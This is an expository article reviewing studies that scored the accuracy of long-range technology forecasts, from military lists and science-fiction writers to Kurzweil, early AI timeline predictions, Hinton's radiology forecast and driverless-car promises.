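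Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, which probably raised the score. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, which probably lowered it, because "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". The list also included forecasts that contradicted each other, which more or less guaranteed that one side would be right. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms.

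| Study | What was checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Within 30 per cent of the horizon | 38–39 per cent up to 10 years, 14 per cent beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects | Within 30 per cent of the horizon | 35 per cent |
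| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for about 2020 | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

*The Year 2000* appears in two of these studies. Albright's judges accepted about 45 per cent of its hundred innovations, while Mullins found that 12 of 32 forecasts from the book (37.5 per cent) succeeded. The studies selected different forecasts and scored them by different rules, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring.

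Kott and Perconti point out that their study checks whether predicted technologies arrived, but not whether important technologies arrived that nobody had predicted. The other studies have the same gap, so a list can score 100 per cent and still miss the most important invention of the period. An army may suffer more from failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon than from waiting for one that never comes.

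### Vague wording, missing probabilities and no baseline

After reviewing these studies and commissioning Mullins's, Muehlhauser concluded for Open Philanthropy that we can learn little from them about how accurate long-range forecasts are. One reason is that the forecasts are often too vague to score. The RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a program that could only do well on IQ tests. The report also gave dates for "reliable weather forecasts" but did not define "reliable."

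Precise forecasts are much more informative, because readers can see how large the error was and decide whether it matters. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 per cent too high. In a 1972 forecast, carbon dioxide in the air reached 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005.

A precise forecast can be hard to check without good records. Two sources gave substantially different figures for the number of Americans aged 14 and over, which a 1967 forecast had tried to predict. Mullins's team could not determine whether 326 of its 761 usable forecasts, or 43 per cent, had come true. The overall success rate would be 20 per cent if all of those had failed and 63 per cent if all had succeeded. The true rate is probably not near either extreme, but the 35 per cent success rate covers only the forecasts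 that were easiest to check.

Missing probabilities are another problem, because without them nobody can check a forecaster's calibration. Most of the old lists give no probabilities, or use words such as "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. Muehlhauser therefore had to reconstruct Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a remark in brackets and the description of a second list.

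A success rate also means little without a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. The best comparison would be with a poll taken at the time or a simple extrapolation of the same quantities, but either is rarely possible with the old lists. Mullins and Fye used random guesses as a baseline, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

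*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models that estimated the probability of an advance in each of many technological capabilities, with 2,393 predictions per model for the years 2005 to 2023. The simple model used only four measures of each capability's past progress. Adding twenty measures of the products on the market made the model worse in most years at identifying which capabilities would advance, and made its higher probabilities overconfident. Without the simple model as a baseline, the extra information might have looked like an improvement. These predictions were for single years, so they provide little evidence about forecasting 30 years ahead.

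Long-range forecasters have also had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who wrote or funded even the most prominent old studies had gone back to check them. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a difference between methods may reflect a difference between subjects or authors, as with the RAND report. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, though the study's list of forecasts may be useful to anyone who wants to score them another way.

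The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies avoid many of these faults. The questions had clear answers and the forecasters gave probabilities. Tetlock also knew how often random guesses would be right, which is one time in three for a question with three possible answers. The drawback is that the studies scored few long-range forecasts. Most questions in Tetlock's later project were about events one to six months ahead. The earlier project covered periods of up to 25 years, but when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had.

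## Science-fiction writers and professional futurists, scored

In 2022 two reviewers scored the predictions of famous individuals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought the record of three science-fiction writers looked "fine", while Dan Luu, a software engineer, found that well-known futurists were nearly always wrong. They reviewed different people and also used different grading standards. Several groups have graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and their results show how much the standard matters.

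### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and gives the results. Karnofsky, who commissioned the scoring, wanted people who had thought hard about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He picked these three because he remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction.

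Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for predictions. It left out their fiction and any predictions unrelated to technology. Contractors helped mark each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions with a horizon of 30 years or more.

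The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, according to how far it departed from what people thought at the time. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was expert consensus and a 3 was speculative but on trend. A 4 was above the trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient, no trend to go off".

| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, leaving out ambiguous ones | 23 of 52 (44 per cent) | 129 of 277 (47 per cent) | 19 of 60 (32 per cent) |
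| All, counting ambiguous ones as wrong | 23 of 66 (35 per cent) | 129 of 325 (40 per cent) | 19 of 67 (28 per cent) |
| Technical capability only | 11 of 15 (73 per cent) | 85 of 167 (51 per cent) | 14 of 34 (41 per cent) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48 per cent) | 14 of 24 (58 per cent) | 1 of 17 (6 per cent) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5, technical, with a definite date | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

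Asimov made some of his best predictions in 1964, the year he also predicted cordless atomic appliances. He said that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. The RAND report of the same year predicted a crewed landing by 2000. Asimov also said that people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. He wrongly predicted ground vehicles that travel a foot or two above the road, and a 2014 World's Fair with life-size ballet inside a revolving television cube.

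Clarke correctly predicted that people would be able to reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive than Asimov's because many of them amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. Heinlein got credit for ruling out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. He also made two contradictory predictions about the common cold, one of which had to be right. In one place he wrote that medicine would conquer it, and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

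Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. Arb's own summary, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, is that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good record, so his verdict depends on how hard the predictions look to him. He also distinguishes being overconfident from having nothing useful to say. Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent success rate was far too low for predictions labelled "very likely", but it would have been respectable for forecasts offered at even odds. He thinks a success rate of 40 to 50 per cent on interesting questions is enough to justify taking long-range forecasts seriously, including those about AI.

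The difficulty ratings are of limited use because the scorers knew how things had turned out. Clarke did better on his difficult predictions (58 per cent) than on the rest (45 per cent). The gap could be luck, since only 24 predictions were rated difficult, but it could also come from hindsight. Scorers are more likely to consider a prediction "prescient" if it came true, and that word is part of the definition of the top rating.

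### Luu's futurists

Luu published his review of futurists' predictions in September 2022. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, sums up its conclusion by calling the futurists' track record "overall quite bad". To avoid choosing his own examples, Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to check. He had written nearly all of the review before he read other people's evaluations.

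Only three people on the list had made enough precise predictions to score. Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future of business, got 10 per cent right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent right, or 4 of 59. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Others, such as Alvin Toffler and Buckminster Fuller, were too vague or made too few checkable predictions.

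Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. That figure matches his own review, in which he counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu's figure of 7 per cent is for a different but overlapping set, a Wikipedia list that an article repeating the 86 per cent claim had cited as evidence.

Luu's explanation is that poor forecasters apply one or two big ideas to every subject, know each subject only well enough to talk about it at a party, and never study their mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea is that progress grows exponentially and that the growth itself speeds up. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. Luu points out that the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Rounding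 up made a great difference to how plausible the forecast looked. To reach a full year within ten years, the annual gain would have to grow by

(1 ÷ 0.5)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7 per cent a year from Kurzweil's figure,

(1 ÷ 0.2)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 17 per cent a year from the American one.

American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the whole decade.

Dixon's mistakes were often about adoption. In 1998 he saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was right about the price, but people had no use for the extra lines once they had mobile phones and broadband.

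For contrast, Luu looked at people who knew one field well. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine scorable predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s gave no dates that could be scored, but Luu thinks they were uncannily accurate about the internet, including their prediction that the web browser would become more important than any operating system.

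The economist Bryan Caplan scored 23 out of 23 with a different method, betting against people who had made rash claims. He won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a month. This method is good at exposing bad forecasts, but as Luu says, it will never predict a big change until the change is almost certain.

These good forecasters are much weaker evidence than the bad ones, because Luu chose them from memory for having been right, and he says this may bias the comparison. Knowledgeable people were not always right either. Steve Ballmer had access to Microsoft's information when he said that the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share, and the engineers who expected nuclear rockets to fly in the 1960s knew their field.

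### Six scores for Kurzweil

Several groups have graded Kurzweil's predictions, so he is the best test of how much the grader matters. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers to check the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He split the text into 172 statements and asked for a grade from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine people gave 531 grades, of which 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false.

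Armstrong told his volunteers to allow Kurzweil two extra years, up to 2011, but to give him no benefit of the doubt where a statement was ambiguous. A trivial prediction counted as much as a bold one. A reader in 1999 also had to be able to understand each statement and benefit from it, which ruled out prophecies that make sense only afterwards.

A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly, rating 30 per cent of statements true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. This group could choose which statements to grade, and its instructions left out the rule about judging each statement separately from its neighbours, so the gap between the two groups is not purely a difference of opinion.

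In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and 34 people supplied 3,078 grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the split as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Some statements were hard to grade. One said that an issue was "complicated by the growing component of most employment's being concerned with" employees' own learning, and a reader of Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked what Kurzweil meant.

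Luu objected that 12 per cent of the grades being "true" does not mean that 12 per cent of the predictions were true. He is right, since if only 12 per cent of graders had marked each statement "true", none would deserve to be called true. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022) reworked the grades statement by statement. It found that 3 of the 105 predictions were true if the average grade had to be below 1.5, 6 if the median had to be 1, 8 if the average had to be below 2, and 14 if "true" only had to be the most common grade.

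| Graders | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86 per cent correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42 per cent of grades true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same | 30 per cent of grades true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24 per cent of grades true or weakly true |
| The same 34, by average grade below 1.5 | 105 for 2019 | 3 per cent of predictions true |
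| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7 per cent right |

Karnofsky, who used the combined figures for "true" and "weakly true", rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu treats anything short of true as false. They disagree about Kurzweil mostly because they disagree about whether a forecaster should get credit for being roughly right.

Comparisons between forecasts are safer when the same scoring rules apply to both. Armstrong's volunteers scored Kurzweil's ten-year predictions at 42 per cent and his twenty-year predictions at 24 per cent. Different volunteers scored each set, but the book, scale and organiser were the same. Mullins found no such decline, but he allowed a larger error for longer forecasts, which Armstrong did not.

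### Disputed items

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 was about cochlear implants, which let some deaf people hear. The most common grade was "True", but enough people gave it a 4 or a 5 to bring the average to about 2.5. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* suggests that the graders had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. Luu marked the prediction correct but thought it was worth little because implant use was already growing steadily in 1999.

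A prediction's score can also depend on whether the grader splits it into separate claims. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, and phones used them to recognise speech and translate text. Genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, remained a niche method. Luu marked the whole prediction wrong because the "and" required both claims to be true, while a grader who split it would have recorded one success and one failure.

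Splitting a forecast can also make it look better than it was. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's assessment split this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks because local roads had not changed.

Scorers also disagree about how late a forecast can come true and still count as correct. Luu rejected the forecast that by 2019 creative computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts. Programs that did this reached the public between 2022 and 2024. Mullins's rule allows a twenty-year forecast to be off by six years, so this one would have counted as correct.

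The longest argument was over Heinlein, who wrote in 1949, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post objected that Heinlein wrote this eight years before Sputnik, the first satellite. Read literally, the prediction was right, because people were in orbit by 1961. Arb's data collector replied that the sentence comes from a passage about a frail Aunt Jane who retires to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The reader found the original passage and agreed that the context supported Arb's interpretation.

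They did not settle Heinlein's prediction that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery) and would be yours when you paid for it.

| What Heinlein may have meant | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people will buy tickets to other planets | Wrong so far |
| Governments will send people to other planets | Wrong so far |
| Machines will travel to other planets | Right, since a probe flew past Venus in 1962 |
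| People could go if somebody paid enough | Untested, since nobody has paid for a crewed flight |

Arb chose the first meaning and marked the prediction wrong. The reader preferred the last, arguing that "when you pay for it" would be pointless unless price was the main obstacle. That reading seems more natural, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove, because nobody can show that the trip was beyond the engineers unless someone pays for it.

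Arb had also made a mistake in Heinlein's favour. It had scored as correct his forecast that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. When the same reader objected, the data collector changed the score to "ambiguous" and paid a $10 reward. "Wrong" would have been fairer, since Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

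Individual disputes like these hardly change the totals. Reversing two of the 60 verdicts on Heinlein would shift his success rate by about three percentage points. The rule for ambiguous cases matters more because it lowers Asimov's rate from 44 to 35 per cent.

### Who was chosen and what counted as a prediction

Karnofsky's choice of writers avoids the most obvious bias, but a reader of his post pointed out a subtler one. Science fiction whose future soon looks ridiculous may never become a classic, so the "Big Three" may owe some of their standing to having guessed well. Asimov also wrote a great deal of popular science, and broadcasters and research institutes had been asking him about the future for decades. Luu's starting list probably has the opposite bias, because people usually become known as futurists by promising dramatic changes, most of which do not happen on time.

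Arb was too generous with vague statements. It scored as right some sentences that said only that something "may well" happen, and an Asimov passage about computers in professional sport that was mostly questions. Luu refused to score anything with a "may" in it, because such a statement cannot turn out false. The rule is sound, but it discards a forecaster's cautious statements and keeps the confident ones. A reader of *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* was annoyed that Luu then criticised the futurists for being too certain, but on reflection accepted that a prediction with no probability or commitment is of little use in a track record.

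Luu also graded alone, and nobody has published a second set of grades for Kaku or Dixon. Arb put its scores online and offered to pay for corrections, which is how the mistake about aircraft was found. Neither review has a baseline, so "fine" and "quite bad" are partly subjective. The evidence rules out Kurzweil's figure of 86 per cent and gives little reason to trust a futurist's exact dates. Asimov's record suggests that a thoughtful person can still get a fair amount right about the direction of technology 50 years ahead.

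### Grading by language model

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other writers would take a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether language models could find and score the predictions instead, using an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. Spicer tried two OpenAI models. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, while the reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17.

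Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model found 15 and matched 10 of Arb's. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because they had little to do with technology, and two about space that it may have merged with others. It gave 7 of the 10 matched predictions the same score as Arb did. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher.

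The model agreed with Arb in seven of ten cases, but with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's and expects that more examples would raise agreement to about 90 per cent. But that would only teach the model to grade as Arb does, so if Arb is too generous, the model would be too. Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty ratings.

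In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a much larger exercise, using GPT-5.1 to grade ten-year-old discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* that he got the idea from reading the old threads and grading them in his head. The model compared 930 articles and their comments with what had happened since, at a cost of about $60, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule*.

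The top-ranked commenter in the resulting *Hall of Fame* averaged an A− over 25 grades. One A+ was for being "clear-eyed" about the strengths of two programming languages and giving a good example, which shows sound judgement rather than a correct prediction. Karpathy did not compare the grades with those of human graders.

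## Dated forecasts about AI, 1957 to 2016

Researchers began making dated forecasts about artificial intelligence almost as soon as the field had a name. On 14 November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan business and military operations. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

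| Forecast for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though people had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Arguably by 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a program's piece for Bach |
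| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Has not happened |

On a generous reading, three of the four came true about 30 years late.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon and Newell's reasoning. Computers had so far solved well-structured problems, which a programmer can state exactly and solve by a known procedure. Executives mostly face ill-structured problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon and Newell believed that computers could solve these too by using heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to decide what to try next. Their own program was already finding proofs in logic, and other programs could tell an O from an A, play a fair game of draughts and design small electric motors. Simon warned his audience, however, that successful examples were "still very few".

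Chess shows how much the forecasters expected heuristics, or rules of thumb, to do. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁸, or about 2 trillion, positions. An IBM chess program of the late 1950s kept only the seven most promising moves at each step and looked two moves ahead for each side. That left 7⁴ = 2,401 positions, which it examined in about eight minutes, at a rate of about five a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. That 40-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings in 40 years, and at that pace a computer of 1967 would have examined only about 400 positions a second. Heuristics would have had to make up the difference, but the best-known program of 1967 only played like an average club player.

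### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser's (2016) review of early AI forecasts traces it to 1960.

Simon also said that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage. If a machine calculates a thousand times as fast as a clerk but moves earth only twice as fast as a man with a digger, a firm gains more by using scarce machines for the calculations and leaving the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services.

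Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was forecasting machines with human-level intelligence. It does change the adoption forecast, since Simon expected plenty of human jobs in 1980. But it does not change the capability forecast, because comparative advantage might keep people working even if machines could do everything. The capability forecast was wrong for both 1980 and 1985, and in late 2026 machines still could not do every kind of human work, especially physical work.

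Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". His evidence was that machines had begun to play games, learn games, handle abstract mathematics and deal with ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By the end of that period, computers could play championship chess, but they could not yet hold a sensible conversation or reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, both of which they could do by 2026.

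Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The article, by Brad Darrach, was about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still trying to find in 2016. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could roam the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

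An article this careless is poor evidence for a sentence with no other source. Minsky later recalled that he had expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years", but this is also weak evidence, because Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981. The 1967 forecast is a better basis for scoring Minsky because it is in his own book.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was unusual in giving a margin of error. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, that is, between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his best guess was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years he had pushed his date back by 16 years in response to the lack of progress.

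### Why success at chess and logic misled them

The early optimists assumed that success on formal problems was representative of thinking in general. Programs had begun to do things that people find hard, such as proving theorems. People who play excellent chess seem clever, so many researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would contain the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they would then only have to apply those principles to other subjects.

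But chess and logic leave out much of what makes other problems hard. In chess, the rules define every legal move, the board shows the whole situation, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program looking for a cup on a cluttered table starts with a grid of brightness values. Nobody could write down the rules for identifying a cup from those values, because people recognise cups without knowing how they do it.

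Machine translation had similar trouble with common sense. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. Grammar and a dictionary don't settle whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen. A person can tell from knowing roughly how big boxes and pens are, but a program would need a vast number of such facts. In 1966 an American committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

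The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. A plausible reason is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate the difficulty.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Both men knew that searching through moves would not work as well as it had in chess. AlphaGo used neural networks, which learn from examples, to judge which moves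 were worth considering.

### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Most early papers on AI gave no dates, so the famous forecasts come from the few researchers who did. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky and much more cautious. In 1961 he pointed out that a computer could imitate only what somebody could describe exactly, and nobody could describe the brain that way. He suggested that recognising patterns might require a new kind of computer in which no single component had an easily described function. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, although in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. He also warned that technological prophecies are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line.

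John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, was not persuaded either. When Minsky bet at the same 1961 discussion that the IBM 704, a computer introduced in 1954, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a long critique of AI for RAND. AI researchers mostly ignored it, but Muehlhauser considers it largely correct.

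In 1972, the British researcher Donald Michie ran the first known poll, asking 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence.

| Poll | What machines would do | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Show intelligence at adult human level | 27 per cent within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50, 42 per cent later |
| Dartmouth conference, 2006 | Simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 7 per cent within 25 years, 11 per cent in 26 to 50, 41 per cent later, 41 per cent never |
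| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 (median) |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives Michie's results as percentages that add up to only 62. These figures are probably numbers of people, which would give nearly the same shares as Muehlhauser's figures in the table.

Only about a quarter of Michie's respondents gave a timetable like Simon's. The median forecast for human-level machines fell between 1992 and 2022, which was still too early, and the largest group chose more than 50 years. Michie ran the poll in 1972, after several disappointments in the field, so it may understate how hopeful the same people had been in 1960.

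Experts have since moved their dates in both directions. The 2006 answers were much more pessimistic than Michie's, though the phrase "every other aspect" set a very high standard. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that respondents to a large 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey a year before.

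### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the gradings of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive in roughly 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they wrote. Experts and non-experts gave similar spreads of dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

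A horizon that never shrinks looks like evidence that forecasters know nothing, but it can be consistent. Someone who thinks AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year should expect a median wait of

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years,

and should give the same answer every year until it arrives. Such a forecaster is saying that past research has brought the goal no closer, though, and few of the people in the collection believed that.

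The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, and all three projected the growth of computer power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The collection has few forecasts from the AI boom of the early 1980s because that boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow task. One of these programs saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

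In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees at conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, while the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to attend such conferences, so the gap may come from who was in each group rather than from what they knew.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

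Part of the capability forecast came true quickly. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. But as of 2025 most of the models were designed to detect one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals whose data they had not been trained on. A 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists who used AI at all at 48 per cent.

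The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. In 2025 hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places, and radiologists' average income was 48 per cent higher than in 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 per cent more radiology jobs by 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. A radiology residency takes five or six years, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would now lack several years of new specialists during a shortage.

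Hinton named two mistakes in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One was about demand. Health care is "elastic", he said, so when reading a scan gets cheaper, doctors order more scans. If AI cuts the time per scan by a fifth, radiologists will be just as busy once the number of scans has risen by

1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 25 per cent.

Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, but AI may have had little to do with it. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points to doctors' fear of being sued and to an ageing population, since older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else.

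Hinton could have found better evidence for elastic demand in 2016. It comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. From 2000 to 2008, scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and *Works in Progress* reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

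He was also wrong about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, 56 per cent more scans would keep every radiologist employed. A reader of the *Works in Progress* article objected that the 36 per cent figure is an average that includes teachers and radiologists who perform procedures, and counts meal breaks as working time. The objection matters because if radiologists spent 70 per cent of the day reading scans, the number of scans would have to more than triple to keep them all employed.

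Law and insurance, which Hinton didn't mention, might have protected radiologists' jobs even if he had been right about demand. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" and still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, finds job losses unlikely in the next five years because growth in imaging should offset the time AI saves.

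### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies made their boldest promises about driverless cars between 2015 and 2017, mostly for dates around 2020.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in large-scale taxi service by 2021 | Never launched; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
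| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Missed |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership all but ends in big American cities by 2025 | Missed |
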